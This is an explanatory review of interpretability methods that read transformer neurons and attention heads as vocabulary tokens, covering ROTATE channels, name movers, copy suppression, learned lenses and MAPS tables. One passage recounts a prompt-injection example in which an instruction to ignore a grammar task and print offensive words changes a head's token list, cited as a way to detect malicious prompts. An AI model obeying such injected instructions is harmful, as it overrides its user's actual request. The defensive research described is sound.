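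A neuron in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B activates positively on code with comparisons and on text about plus and minus signs, and negatively on phrases such as "it wasn't until 1817". Its output channels fit both kinds of text. One channel, for "negative" and "positive", has positive skewness, so a positive activation promotes those words. Others, for "wasn't", "until" and "wait", have negative skewness, so a negative activation, which reverses the scores, promotes them.

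### Tests on running models

Avrahamy and colleagues tested 100 random neurons from each of two layers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it. A language model described each channel using the channel's top 50 tokens and the texts that matched it best, so the descriptions, unlike the channels, don't come from weights alone.

For the faithfulness test, a language model wrote 40 examples that matched a description of a gate channel and 40 that didn't. A channel passed if the matching examples activated the neuron significantly more than the others. For the completeness test, a judge model received a text that strongly activated the neuron, along with five descriptions, four of them from other neurons. It had to pick the description that explained the activation. The main comparison used the 15 SAE features most similar to each neuron, described in the same way.

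| | Llama, layer 18 | Llama, layer 22 | Gemma, layer 4 | Gemma, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, ROTATE | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Faithfulness, SAE features | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Faithfulness, random | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Completeness, ROTATE | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Completeness, SAE features | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Completeness, random | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

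Faithfulness was between 0.33 and 0.45 when the SAE features were given ready-made descriptions from a public database. ROTATE did better in every case, though more than half of its channels in Gemma still failed the faithfulness test. However, the SAEs were trained to decompose the residual stream, not neuron weights, and ROTATE had 50 channels per weight vector to match with a text instead of 15.

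The simpler method of repeatedly taking and masking the top tokens of W_U w had a faithfulness of only 0.10 and a completeness of 0.04 on 20 Gemma neurons, so going further down the ordinary token list evidently doesn't separate a neuron's concepts.

The channels also helped describe whole neurons. For each of 150 Llama neurons, Avrahamy and colleagues merged the channel descriptions into one for positive activations and one for negative, and a judge model compared these with descriptions from two other methods. Overall, ROTATE won two to three times as often as it lost. It won 63–69% of comparisons on moderately strong activations, those ranked 100 to 500, against descriptions based only on the texts that activate a neuron most. On the 100 strongest activations, it roughly tied with descriptions that also used the ordinary token lists.

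This pattern fits the finding that neurons are most consistent at their strongest activations. But the judge's instructions also favoured ROTATE, because a description was supposed to win if any one of its themes fitted the text, with no penalty for the others. One winning description listed workplace interactions, code overrides, philosophical concepts, login terms, cardinal directions and several other themes. A long list like this is more likely to contain a match, even if it describes the neuron poorly.

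### Whether the channels belong to the neuron

Maximising kurtosis can produce a clear token list that has little to do with the neuron. Statisticians know this problem from projection pursuit, the search for interesting directions in data. According to *Wasserstein Projection Pursuit of Non-Gaussian Signals* (2023), such a search "can spot fake signal amidst complete noise" when there are many dimensions relative to the number of data points. Gemma-2-2B has 256,000 tokens and 2,304 dimensions, or about 111 tokens per dimension, but this ratio does not rule out the problem. According to *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I* (2026), all projections of random data look normally distributed when the ratio becomes very large. That result concerns the overall shape of the distribution, so a single extreme token can still raise the kurtosis without visibly changing the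 shape.

If the entries of Gemma's unembedding vectors were independent and normally distributed, a random w would have a kurtosis of about 0. Tilting w towards an arbitrary token's vector until its cosine similarity with the original w fell to 0.6 would put that token's score about 0.8 × √2304, or 38, standard deviations above the mean. That score alone would raise the kurtosis to about 8. With λ = 0.3, the value that did best in tuning, the kurtosis term would lower the loss by 0.3 × log 9, or about 0.66, while the regularisation would add only 0.4. The tilted vector would therefore have a lower loss than the original w, even though the token was arbitrary.

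The search often ended at glitch tokens, which barely occur in training and have vectors of extreme length. Avrahamy and colleagues masked the known ones from the start. Masking removes the worst cases, but ordinary tokens can have the same effect. A direction that points at "ride" will probably also raise the scores of "riding" and "rides". A coherent list of tokens is therefore not evidence that the concept comes from the neuron.

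The regularisation only partly solves the problem. Judging by the runs without masking, a single channel has a cosine similarity of only about 0.4 with its neuron. Together, the 50 channels reconstruct the original vector w with a similarity above 0.95, but the average of 50 vectors that each had a similarity of 0.4 with w and otherwise pointed in unrelated directions would also have a similarity of about 0.95 with w. Four runs from different random starts found similar channels, with an average similarity of 0.9, but this isn't conclusive either, because all four used the same W_U and its structure could have led them to similar results.

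Avrahamy and colleagues also looked up the channels' top tokens in the ordinary projections of 20 gate vectors. Only 2.9% were among the neuron's top 200 tokens, and the median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000. They take this as a sign that channels reveal tokens that an ordinary projection would never show. However, the median rank is also close to the 128,000 expected for randomly chosen tokens. But chance would put only 0.08% of tokens in the top 200, so the channels have some connection with the neuron's own list.

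The case for ROTATE therefore depends on the tests that run the models. In the comparison with random baselines, the judge usually preferred a neuron's own channel to channels from four other neurons, so an arbitrary direction with a clear token list probably wouldn't pass these tests. But any such direction near w might still pass. The descriptions draw on texts whose internal vectors point along v, and because v is partly aligned with w_gate, such texts tend to open the gate whether or not the model uses v as a unit.

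The ablations have a similar weakness. Removing a channel from w_gate brought the neuron's activation close to zero on texts that matched that channel and left it almost unchanged on texts that matched other channels. But removing a unit-length channel v subtracts (w_gate · v)(v · x) from the gate value, and a text matches v when v · x is larger than the dot product of x with any other channel. Removing a nearby direction with no special role would also lower the activations on these texts, though probably not all the way to zero.

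For the output side, Avrahamy and colleagues inserted w_out into a prompt that makes the model repeat a word, and counted how often the model produced a channel's top tokens. Removing that channel from w_out reduced the share of these tokens by 87–90%, while removing a different channel raised it by 14–24% on average. One can therefore remove a channel from the vector without destroying the others, but the experiment didn't measure what the neuron contributes to ordinary text.

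The results also depend on the layer. Avrahamy and colleagues chose layers where they expected the weights to match the vocabulary well. In five other layers, completeness was 36–44%, compared with 49–60% in the chosen ones. The lower range is still well above chance, but no better than the SAE features' completeness in the chosen layers.

A more direct control would tilt w towards a channel from a different neuron until it was as similar to w as a real channel is, and run the same tests on the resulting artificial channel. If these artificial channels scored near the random baseline, the real ones would very probably reflect concepts that the neuron uses. If they scored almost as well as the real ones, most of ROTATE's advantage would come from staying near w while pointing at some clear group of tokens.

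## What an attention head writes, read as tokens

A neuron always adds the same vector, scaled up or down, so one token list covers all its inputs. An attention head has no fixed output direction. Its output at position i is h_i = Σ_j a_ij W_VO x_j, which depends on where the head attends and on what the residual stream contains there. W_VO determines what the head writes when it attends to a position. The attention weights a_ij come from a second matrix, the query-key matrix W_QK. To compute them, the head takes x_i · W_QK x_j for each position j up to i, divides by a constant, and applies a softmax over the results.

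### Dividing a head's output by source position

A head's score for token w splits into one amount per source position, a_ij (u_w · W_VO x_j). Take the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". A made-up head at the last word could have these scores:

| Source | Attention weight | Mary, at full attention | John, at full attention | Score, Mary | Score, John |
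|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 0.6 | 10 | 2 | 6.0 | 1.2 |
| "John", both mentions | 0.2 | 2 | 10 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| all other words | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Sum | 1 | | | 6.6 | 3.4 |

The head scores Mary 3.2 higher than the other name. If 0.4 of its attention went to each name instead, with W_VO unchanged, both names would score 5.0. The head copies whichever name it attends to, and the gap comes entirely from the attention weights. The head's top-token list would not show this, because both names are near the top either way.

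*Summing Up the Facts* uses this division to sort heads that help with prompts such as "[athlete] plays the sport of". Subject heads use the athlete's name to raise mostly the correct sport's logit. Relation heads use the words "plays the sport of" to raise the logits of many sports. Mixed heads draw on both. The correct sport receives contributions from both the name and the relation words, but many wrong answers that receive only one of these also rank high in the model's output.

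But the position a head attends to may hold information about other words, because earlier layers can move information between positions. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) describes a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to an unrelated "a" in a text about a trip to Zambia. An earlier head had written information about Zambia to the position of "a". Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention weight from 0.87 to 0.08. So the head was responding to a mismatch between countries, which a reader could not infer from the word "a".

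### Name movers in GPT-2 Small

The Mary and John sentence comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which traces how GPT-2 Small completes it. On 100,000 sentences of this kind, the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time, and the right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the other name's.

Projecting a head's output at the last position onto u_Mary − u_John measures how much the head raises the logit of Mary relative to John. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial that repeats part of the study, notes that the offset in GPT-2's final LayerNorm still biases the comparison, because it adds about 1 more to the logit of "John" than to that of "Mary" on every input. The demo therefore uses each sentence twice, with a different name as the right answer each time, so that the offset cancels in the average. The average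 logit difference between the right and wrong names on its eight prompts is 3.55, or odds of about 35 to 1.

Wang and colleagues started by intervening on heads rather than projecting their outputs. They replaced what a single head sends to the output with what it sends on a sentence with three unrelated names, and left the other heads unchanged. Later feed-forward layers could still react, so this measured the head's direct effect only approximately. Replacing L9H6, L9H9 or L10H0 greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct name, while replacing L10H7 or L11H10 increased it.

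The projections showed that the more the first three heads attended to a name, the more they wrote in the direction of that name's token vector, with a correlation above 0.81 on 500 sentences. On average, 0.59 of their attention went to the right name. Wang and colleagues called these heads name movers. The other two heads, called negative name movers, write in the opposite direction to the token vectors of the names they attend to.

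Wang and colleagues also tested whether this was peculiar to these sentences by simulating what each head would write if it attended fully to a name. They took the residual stream at the name's position after the first feed-forward layer, multiplied it by W_VO and projected the result into vocabulary space. For all three name movers, the name was among the top five tokens in over 95% of 1,000 samples, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When they reversed the sign of W_VO, the name was among the top five in 98% of samples for the negative heads, compared with 12% for an average head.

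Ablating all three name movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads took over. Wang and colleagues examined what the eight heads with the largest direct effects after the ablation had done before it. Four had already behaved much like name movers, two had copied both names equally, and two had mainly copied the wrong name.

Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, had made the model robust to such losses. Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia models were trained without it and also compensate for such losses.

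The full account includes 26 heads. With the outputs of all other heads set to their averages, the model kept 87% of its logit difference. But Wang and colleagues found sets of heads whose removal affected this reduced model and the full model very differently, so the account probably leaves out heads that matter.

### Copy suppression

One of the negative heads, L10H7, is the head that McDougall and colleagues later found to suppress repetition. It lowers "love" after "All's fair in love and", "Adobe" in a text about passwords for Adobe users, and "Beijing" in one about a university in Beijing. The resulting token lists have no common theme. They make sense only together with the head's attention pattern, which works in three steps:

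1. Earlier components predict a token that has already occurred in the text.
2. W_QK matches this prediction with the token's earlier occurrence, so the head attends there.
3. W_VO writes a vector that lowers the token's logit.

The same rule explains the head's odd behaviour on the Mary and John sentence. The name movers predict "Mary", so L10H7 attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit, even though the prediction is correct.

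McDougall and colleagues checked the steps separately. In 78.24% of cases in web text where the head attended strongly to a token, that token's logit was among the ten it lowered most. The weights alone show the same tendency for most of the vocabulary, both in which tokens' logits W_VO lowers and in which tokens W_QK favors for attention.

They then tested how much of the head's effect the rule accounts for. For each source position, they kept only the part of the head's output that lay along the source token's own unembedding vector, and only if it lowered that token. They also replaced the output from all source positions with averages, except for the 5% whose tokens the model was most strongly predicting. They compared the results with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical and grows as they differ:

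effect explained = 1 − D_rule / D_removed

D_removed is the average divergence from the model's normal predictions when the head's whole direct effect is replaced with its average, and D_rule is the divergence when only the part that follows the rule remains. The rule explained 76.9% of the effect when both the output and the attention were restricted, 81.1% when only the output was, and 95.2% when only the attention was.

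The 81.1% is unusually strong support for reading a component's output as tokens. A head in GPT-2 Small can write in 64 independent directions, and McDougall and colleagues kept one direction per source token, which they chose in advance from the unembedding matrix. However, the test used the head's real attention weights, so the rule doesn't predict how strongly the head suppresses a token on a given text.

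Copy suppression also contributes to self-repair, because L10H7 has less to suppress once the name movers are gone. McDougall and colleagues removed the name movers and measured how much each later head's contribution to the logit difference rose. L10H7 and L11H10 accounted for 39% of the total increase.

### Suppression in other models and tasks

A head can support the right answer by lowering the score of a wrong one, so the right answer may not be near the top of the head's token list. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) studies prompts that contain a false statement, where a model can either repeat the false answer or recall the true one. The heads that supported the true answer attended mainly to the false one and lowered its logit. Removing two heads in GPT-2 Small that were already known to suppress copying reduced the share of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%.

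Kniazev and Fijalkow's Sudoku model has heads that lower the logits of digits already present in a row, column or box and raise the logits of missing ones. To check this reading, they replaced the outputs of three heads with their averages over 1,280 puzzles and measured the logits of illegal moves, which repeat a digit in a row, column or box.

| Area the head covers | Change for illegal moves in that area | Change for illegal moves in a similar area |
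|---|---|---|
| columns 4–6 | +1.43 | −0.17 |
| rows 7–9 | +1.69 | −0.22 |
| box 5 | +0.94 | −0.11 |

Illegal moves became more likely relative to other moves only in the area each head covers. A shift shared by all logits would have changed both columns equally. Later layers could still change their outputs in response, so the result shows that the heads' direct effects persist to the model's output. The check covers only three of the model's 64 heads.

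### Lenses that learn to read heads

Direct projection assumes that W_U can decode a head's output, which is doubtful in early layers. A learned lens replaces W_U with a matrix fitted to the head. In *Attention Lens*, Sakarvadia, Khan and colleagues (2023) trained one such matrix for each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 Small. They trained each lens to turn its head's output into token scores that matched the model's final predictions as closely as possible. Together, the lenses have about 5.5 billion parameters, more than 30 times as many as the model.

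Sakarvadia and colleagues report that the lenses give richer token lists than W_U, but had not yet tested this quantitatively. In one example, they asked GPT-2 to correct the grammar of a sentence. The lens for L9H8 listed mostly punctuation and common words such as "and" and "of". When they added an instruction to ignore that request and print "Nazi", "German", "Holocaust" and "Reich" appeared near the top of the list. They suggest that lenses could help detect malicious prompts.

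But a lens can also rank a token first when the head adds nothing to that token's score. Suppose the token vectors are (2, 1, 0) for Paris and (2, −1, 0) for Rome, and a head writes (0, 0, 1) in texts about France and (0, 0, −1) in texts about Italy. The head adds nothing to either token's score. But texts about France continue with "Paris" more often, so a lens can match the final predictions better by converting the third entry into a higher score for Paris. Its list for the head's output in those texts would then have "Paris" at the top. The output does contain information about the country, which later components may use, but the lens converted that information into "Paris".

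Che, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Counting Circuits*, found signs of this problem in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images and text. They gave it 2,000 images with one to ten coloured polygons and trained a lens for each of its 784 heads, using a smaller design than the original Attention Lens. On average, the top token from a head's lens matched the model's final answer 40.5% of the time. But when they swapped head outputs between images with different numbers of dots, only 43 heads had much effect on the answer.

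Their alternative, HeadLens, trains one map per layer on the summed output of all 28 heads and then applies it to each head separately:

scores = W_U N(A h + b)

Here A is the learned matrix, b is the learned offset, and N is the final normalisation. With HeadLens, the average agreement with the final answer was only 15.7%, but a few heads in layer 26 stood out clearly. The individual lenses also picked out these heads, but many other heads looked nearly as good.

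HeadLens reduces the problem because it can't fit a separate map to each head, but A and b are still trained to match the final answer. All heads in a layer also share the offset b, so even a head that writes nothing gets b's token list. Che and colleagues argue that HeadLens measures what each head really contributes, which seems too strong a claim for a method with a learned map. Comparing its lists with those from plain W_U h on the same heads would show how much of each list comes from A and b.

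### A lens made from the heads themselves

Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026), in *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, built a lens without training. They first looked for heads that help vision-language models read text in images, or optical character recognition (OCR). They placed random English words on photographs, asked four models to transcribe them, and projected each head's output just before the answer. They scored each head by the average probability its projection gave to the right word. Replacing the outputs of the top 10% of heads with averages destroyed the models' ability to do the task, while doing the same to an equal number of random late-layer heads did less damage.

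They then added up the W_VO matrices of these heads into a single matrix L. For a residual-stream vector x at any layer, the lens computes

W_U N(L x)

which is roughly what the heads would write together if they all attended fully to x. The heads turned out to do more than read text. In Qwen3-VL-8B, forcing them to attend to a bird's wing made the model output "feathers", and the lens gives readable words for parts of an image from layer 0 on, where W_U alone gives mostly noise.

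A lens made from any heads might produce plausible words, so Feucht and colleagues compared their lens with one made from random heads. They used each lens to locate objects in photographs and measured average precision, which is higher when an object's name scores high only where the object appears.

| | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-2B |
|---|---|---|
| W_U alone | 0.374 | 0.462 |
| Lens from random heads | 0.302 | 0.224 |
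| Lens from OCR heads | 0.407 | 0.463 |

The choice of heads clearly matters, but the gain over W_U alone is small in the larger model and almost zero in the smaller one. These figures use each token's highest probability across all layers, which favours W_U because it works well in late layers. The lens had a much larger advantage in early and middle layers when the task was only to tell whether an image contained an object.

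Feucht and colleagues also used the lens in reverse to edit a model's representations of images. They used an approximate inverse of L to convert the token vectors for "tractor" and "revolver" into residual-stream directions, then replaced the tractor direction with the revolver direction in Qwen3-VL-8B's representation of a photograph. The model described the tractor as a revolver modified to look like a classic car. Across 256 photographs, such edits worked better than edits with the unembedding vectors. This is good evidence that the model uses these directions, which a readable list of tokens alone could not provide.

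### Heads that write for later components

A head's token list can be uninformative even when the head is essential to the answer. In the Mary and John circuit, the name movers choose the right name because four earlier heads, which Wang and colleagues call S-inhibition heads, steer their attention away from "John". They do this by changing the name movers' queries, the part of the attention calculation that comes from the current position. Part of what the S-inhibition heads write identifies the name "John", but more of their effect comes from information about where "John" first occurred.

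This position information comes from still earlier heads that detect the repeated name. Wang and colleagues replaced those heads' outputs with outputs from sentences where the position information was different. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as replacing the S-inhibition heads' outputs did. Changing the names but keeping their positions had less than 8% of that effect. So these heads mainly pass on a position, and no token in the vocabulary stands for "the fourth word of this sentence".

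The circuit's dependence on repetition also shows in the model's mistakes. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeated the right name, such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. Repeating the wrong name instead reduced the error rate to 0.4%.

The counting heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B show that a head's importance and the readability of its token list can differ widely. Che and colleagues measured importance by swapping a head's output between images and recording how much the answer's logit difference changed.

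| Head | Importance | Attention on the image | Correct count in top 10 | Correct count at the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L26H26 | 0.801 | 3% | 83% | 55% |
| L26H25 | 0.716 | 31% | 92% | 77% |
| L18H10 | 0.521 | 94% | 13% | 3% |
| L16H1 | 0.393 | 90% | 10% | 0% |

L18H10 and L16H1 are the fourth and fifth most important heads, but HeadLens hardly ever finds the correct count in their outputs. With ten equally common counts, a list that always contained the same number would also be right 10% of the time. Che and colleagues think heads like these move information from the image to the text, where later heads turn it into a number. The attention figures fit this, but the two heads might also write the count in a form HeadLens can't decode.

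A token list from one task can also miss a head's other uses. Luger and colleagues examined an early head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had found helps measure the width of a line of text. On ordinary text, it also connects the parts of long words and the two tokens that make up a year such as 1776.

Even the name movers, whose lists are among the clearest, write something that their lists don't capture. To test what makes the backup heads take over, McDougall and colleagues removed part of the outputs of the name movers and L10H7, and passed the resulting change to the queries of the later heads. The part they removed lies along the right name's unembedding vector, the direction that puts "Mary" at the top of the list. The contributions of most backup heads to the logit difference hardly changed, so losing this part alone does not make them take over. These heads must respond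 mainly to the loss of other directions in the name movers' outputs.

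## Weight matrices as tables of token pairs

The token lists for the name movers came from running GPT-2 on sentences. But a head's W_VO is the same for every input, so one can also calculate in advance what the head would write for each token it might attend to. The result is a table of token pairs that depends only on the weights.

### Two tables for each head

Elhage and colleagues derived these tables for models with one attention layer and no feed-forward layers, where every head reads plain embeddings. Write e_s for the embedding of token s, and leave out normalisation, biases and position. A head that attends fully to s writes W_VO e_s, which adds u_t · W_VO e_s to the logit of token t. For all pairs of tokens at once, this is the value-output table

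W_U W_VO W_E

with a column for each source token s and a row for each output token t. The query-key table covers attention. If d is the current token, its attention score for an earlier token s, before the softmax, is e_d · W_QK e_s, so the whole table is

W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E

As an example, give France the embedding (1, 0) and Italy (0, 1), and keep the unembedding vectors (2, 1) for Paris and (2, −1) for Rome. A head whose W_VO has the rows (0, 0) and (2, −2) then produces these entries:

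| Source token | Vector the head writes | Paris | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | (0, 2) | 2 | −2 |
| Italy | (0, −2) | −2 | 2 |

Attending to a country raises the score of its capital, and one can see this without running the model.

Together, the two tables link a source token, the current token and a possible next token. Elhage and colleagues found that this explains some odd mistakes. Suppose a head attends from "in" and from "at" back to "keep", and that attending to "keep" raises the logits of both "mind" and "bay". The head then helps with "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", but it also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. The source token alone determines which next tokens the head raises, so the head can't match "mind" with "in" and "bay" with "at".

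The query-key table is harder to interpret than the value-output table. The softmax compares source tokens for one current token at a time, so adding the same number to all of that token's scores doesn't change the attention weights. This means a score of 5 for one current token can't be compared with a score of 3 for another. Size is also a problem, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives each table about 2.5 billion entries.

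### Copying heads

In a copying head, the large entries of the value-output table are on the diagonal, where the source and output tokens are the same. Some heads copy less literally. The name "Ralph" is usually one token that includes the preceding space, but at the start of a paragraph it splits into "R" and "alph". Elhage and colleagues found heads that attend from "R" back to the full name and then raise the logit of "alph".

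"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" used eigenvalues to count copying heads automatically. A positive eigenvalue means that some weighted group of tokens raises its own scores. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying heads, which agreed with the tables.

The measure can be wrong about individual tokens. If attending to A adds 4 to A's score and −2 to B's, and attending to B adds 3 to A's score and −1 to B's, the table's eigenvalues are 1 and 2. Both are positive, yet attending to B lowers B's score. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the table's diagonal entries, so positive eigenvalues show only that a head copies on average. Elhage and colleagues call them strong evidence of copying but not proof.

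### Extending the tables to all weights

Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended this approach to every weight matrix in a full-sized transformer. They worked mostly with GPT-2 Medium, whose embeddings are tied, so W_U is the transpose of W_E. Their starting point is a right inverse of W_E, a matrix E′ for which W_E E′ is the identity. Inserting this product between two vectors leaves their dot product unchanged:

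x · y = (W_U x) · (E′ y)

The first factor is the vocabulary projection of x. If x is a residual-stream vector and y is a neuron's key, then E′ y has one number per token, and the key's response to x is a sum over tokens. The same step turns an attention score into

x_i · W_QK x_j = (W_U x_i) · (E′ W_QK E′ᵀ) (W_U x_j)

where the matrix in the middle is a table of token pairs. For W_VO, the table is W_U W_VO E′ᵀ.

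These equations hold for any vectors, including random ones, as long as W_E has a right inverse. One can therefore always rewrite the model's calculations in terms of tokens, but whether the result is readable depends on the model. Dar and colleagues assume that residual-stream vectors have meaningful projections and argue that the weights that interact with these vectors should then too.

For E′, Dar and colleagues use the transpose of W_E, which is W_U itself, rather than the usual pseudo-inverse. The transpose gives the dot product of a vector y with each token vector, which measures how much y resembles each token. The pseudo-inverse would instead give coefficients for a sum of token vectors that equals y. GPT-2 Medium has about 50,000 tokens and 1,024 dimensions, so many sets of coefficients would work. The pseudo-inverse gives the set with the smallest sum of squares, which tends to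 assign small coefficients to many tokens.

The difference between the transpose and the pseudo-inverse matters because people read only the top entries of a projection, not all 50,000. Dar and colleagues tested the effect of this by keeping only the top k entries of each projection and recalculating the dot product. For random vectors and k = 1,000, the cosine similarity between the recalculated and true dot products was 0.83 with the transpose and 0.10 with the pseudo-inverse. The pseudo-inverse does better with much longer lists because it is exact when all entries are kept. The case for the transpose is also weaker in GPT-2 Large, where the pseudo-inverse did better for most list lengths but varied erratically.

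With the transpose, the value-output table becomes W_U W_VO W_E, the same table that Elhage and colleagues used. The framework leaves the table's entries unchanged, but it justifies using the table in later layers, where heads no longer read plain embeddings. This justification holds only approximately, because the equations above are not exact with the transpose.

Dar and colleagues list the highest-scoring pairs for some heads in GPT-2 Medium. One head in layer 21 links parts of names with whole names, such as "Ram" with "Ramos" and "Hug" with "Hughes". A head in layer 20 links prepositions with nouns that follow them, as in "on behalf" and "under regime". Another, in layer 19, links a word's first letter with its last token, such as "R" with "senal", from "Arsenal". They picked these heads by hand from the model's 384, so the examples do not show how common such clear tables are.

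### Aligning and stitching models

If weights have a meaning in terms of tokens, we should be able to compare models that share a vocabulary but have different internal coordinates. Dar and colleagues tried this with versions of BERT (an older language model that fills in missing words) trained from different random starts. They projected the weight vectors of two versions into vocabulary space, correlated every vector in one with every vector in the other, and averaged the absolute correlations for each pair of layers. An algorithm then matched the layers one to one to maximize the total correlation.

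Layers mostly matched the layer with the same number in the other model. Without the projection, the matching looked random, but that is a weak comparison because separately trained models have unrelated coordinates whatever their weights encode. The result does show that the projections capture some property of a layer that recurs when the model is retrained. Because each score is an average over very many vectors, that property could be crude, such as how strongly the layer's weights favour common tokens.

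The second experiment, called stitching, moved a residual-stream vector from one model to another. Dar and colleagues fine-tuned the last three layers of the smallest GPT-2 to classify film reviews from the IMDB website as positive or negative. They then ran the reviews through GPT-2 Medium, which had no such training, and translated its vectors x_A for the small model's last layers:

x_B = (E_B⁺)ᵀ W_U,A x_A

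Here W_U,A projects the vector into the shared vocabulary, and E_B⁺, the pseudo-inverse of the small model's embedding matrix, maps the result into the small model's coordinates. The pseudo-inverse was used because nobody had to read the intermediate list of vocabulary scores, so there was no reason to truncate it.

In 3 of 11 runs with different random seeds, the combined model reached about 70% accuracy when the vectors came from GPT-2 Medium's top layers. The other eight runs were not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The three successes are hard to explain unless the vocabulary scores carry some usable information between the models. But sorting reviews into two classes requires little more than one direction that separates praise from criticism, and vectors in the top layers are already the closest to the model's output. A reliable common space would have worked in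 most of the runs.

### Searching the tables for known relations

Looking through the tables by hand is slow, and it favours the heads that happen to be readable. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, search all heads for relations chosen in advance. Their method, MAPS, starts from a set of token pairs (s, t) that share a relation, such as France and Paris. A head's relation score is

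φ = share of pairs for which t is among the k highest scores in the column for s

Elhelo and Geva set k to 10 for most relations and to 25 for the Llama-3.1 models, whose vocabulary is more than twice as large. For copying, they use 1 and 3. They count a head as implementing a relation if its score is at least 15%. To find heads that suppress t, they reverse the signs in the table.

They applied this to 20 relations in six models: GPT-2 XL, Phi-2, two sizes of Pythia and two of Llama-3.1. The relations cover knowledge, grammar, translation and simple operations such as naming a word's first letter. In Pythia 12B, 31 heads passed the threshold for country to capital, and the best scored 0.97. Most of the heads that passed for any relation were in the middle and upper layers.

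The threshold is low. Pythia's vocabulary has only 32 usable country and capital pairs, so a head needs five of them to pass. Elhelo and Geva tested the threshold on random matrices whose entries had the same mean and spread as those of the real matrices. None of the random matrices passed for five of the models, and five passed for GPT-2 XL, compared with 250 of its 1,200 real heads.

This rules out chance, but it doesn't test whether the score comes from similarity between the token vectors. The vectors for "big" and "bigger" are probably similar, so a head that passed its input on unchanged might score well on adjectives and their comparatives. A random matrix destroys that similarity. Replacing W_VO with the identity matrix would show how much of the score comes from similar vectors alone.

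### Comparing the tables with running models

Elhelo and Geva also checked whether the relation scores predict what heads do on real text. They gave the models short prompts such as "This is a document about England", projected each head's output at the last word, and recorded how often the related token was among the top k tokens. They did this once with normal attention and once with each head attending only to the last word, then correlated the results with the relation scores across all heads. The table shows some of the correlations for Llama-3.1 8B.

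| Relation | Head attends only to the last word | Normal attention |
|---|---|---|
| Name copying | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Country to capital | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Word to antonym | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Word to last letter | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Product to company | 0.46 | 0.49 |

Most of the 19 relations tested in this model had correlations above 0.7 in the first condition. The low correlations are partly due to relations that hardly any head implements. Even for country to capital, only 5 heads in this model passed the threshold, so a few high-scoring heads can strongly influence the correlation. In Pythia 12B, normal attention lowered the correlation for name copying from 0.86 to 0.57, which suggests that the tables are a better guide to what some heads can do than to what they usually do.

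The removal experiment is stronger evidence. For each relation, Elhelo and Geva set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to zero at the last position of a prompt such as "The capital of France is". They compared the accuracy with that after removing equally many random heads, and also tested other tasks that depend mostly on different heads. These are some of the results for Pythia 12B:

| Relation | Nothing removed | Relation heads removed | Random heads removed | Other tasks, nothing removed | Other tasks, relation heads removed |
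|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Year to following year | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Name copying | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Copying | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Adjective to comparative | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.63 |

General damage to the model can't explain the drop for capitals, because accuracy on the other tasks did not fall at all. For comparatives, accuracy on the other tasks also fell considerably, so general damage may explain part of the drop.

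But the experiment removed up to 150 heads, or about a tenth of the model, including some that scored below the 15% threshold. It therefore shows that the top-ranked heads are jointly necessary for the task, but not that each head above 15% contributes to it. The effect was often smaller in the Llama-3.1 models, though it was still larger than in both comparisons for 9 of 11 relations.

MAPS also found the name movers in GPT-2 Small, along with 25 other heads that have similar tables. Earlier work on the Mary and John sentences had not identified these 25 heads. They may do the same job on other text, or they may do less than their tables suggest.

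### Long embeddings and names of several tokens

A search for known relations misses any that nobody thought to look for. Dar and colleagues avoided this by taking the highest entries in the whole table, but those entries depend on the lengths of the token vectors. Doubling the length of e_s doubles every score in its column, so a few tokens with long embeddings can fill the list even if the head doesn't treat them differently from other tokens.

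Elhelo and Geva correct for this by first ranking the source tokens by how much the head amplifies them,

|W_VO e_s| / |e_s|

where the bars stand for length. They take the 30 tokens with the highest ratios and list the top five output tokens for each. In GPT-2 XL, the resulting pairs had almost nothing in common with the highest entries of the table: on average, only 1% of the pairs in either list were in both. The ratio removes the effect of the source token's length, but a long unembedding vector can still push an output token up the list.

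They then asked GPT-4o to describe any pattern in the lists. It found one for 62% of the heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B, including a head that maps "day" to "month" and "month" to "year". GPT-4o agreed with human judgement about whether a pattern was present in 80% of cases. These results give some indication of how readable the lists are, but they don't show whether a head applies the pattern on real text.

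The tables also have no entries for multi-token names. Elhelo and Geva collected such names for 11 relations and repeated the correlation test in three models, using the relation scores from single-token names. The correlation fell by more than 0.05 in only 11 of 64 comparisons, and never by more than 0.13. So heads that map single-token country names to capitals generally do the same for multi-token ones. The output must still be a single token, and a table of token pairs can't represent an idiom or a position in the sentence.

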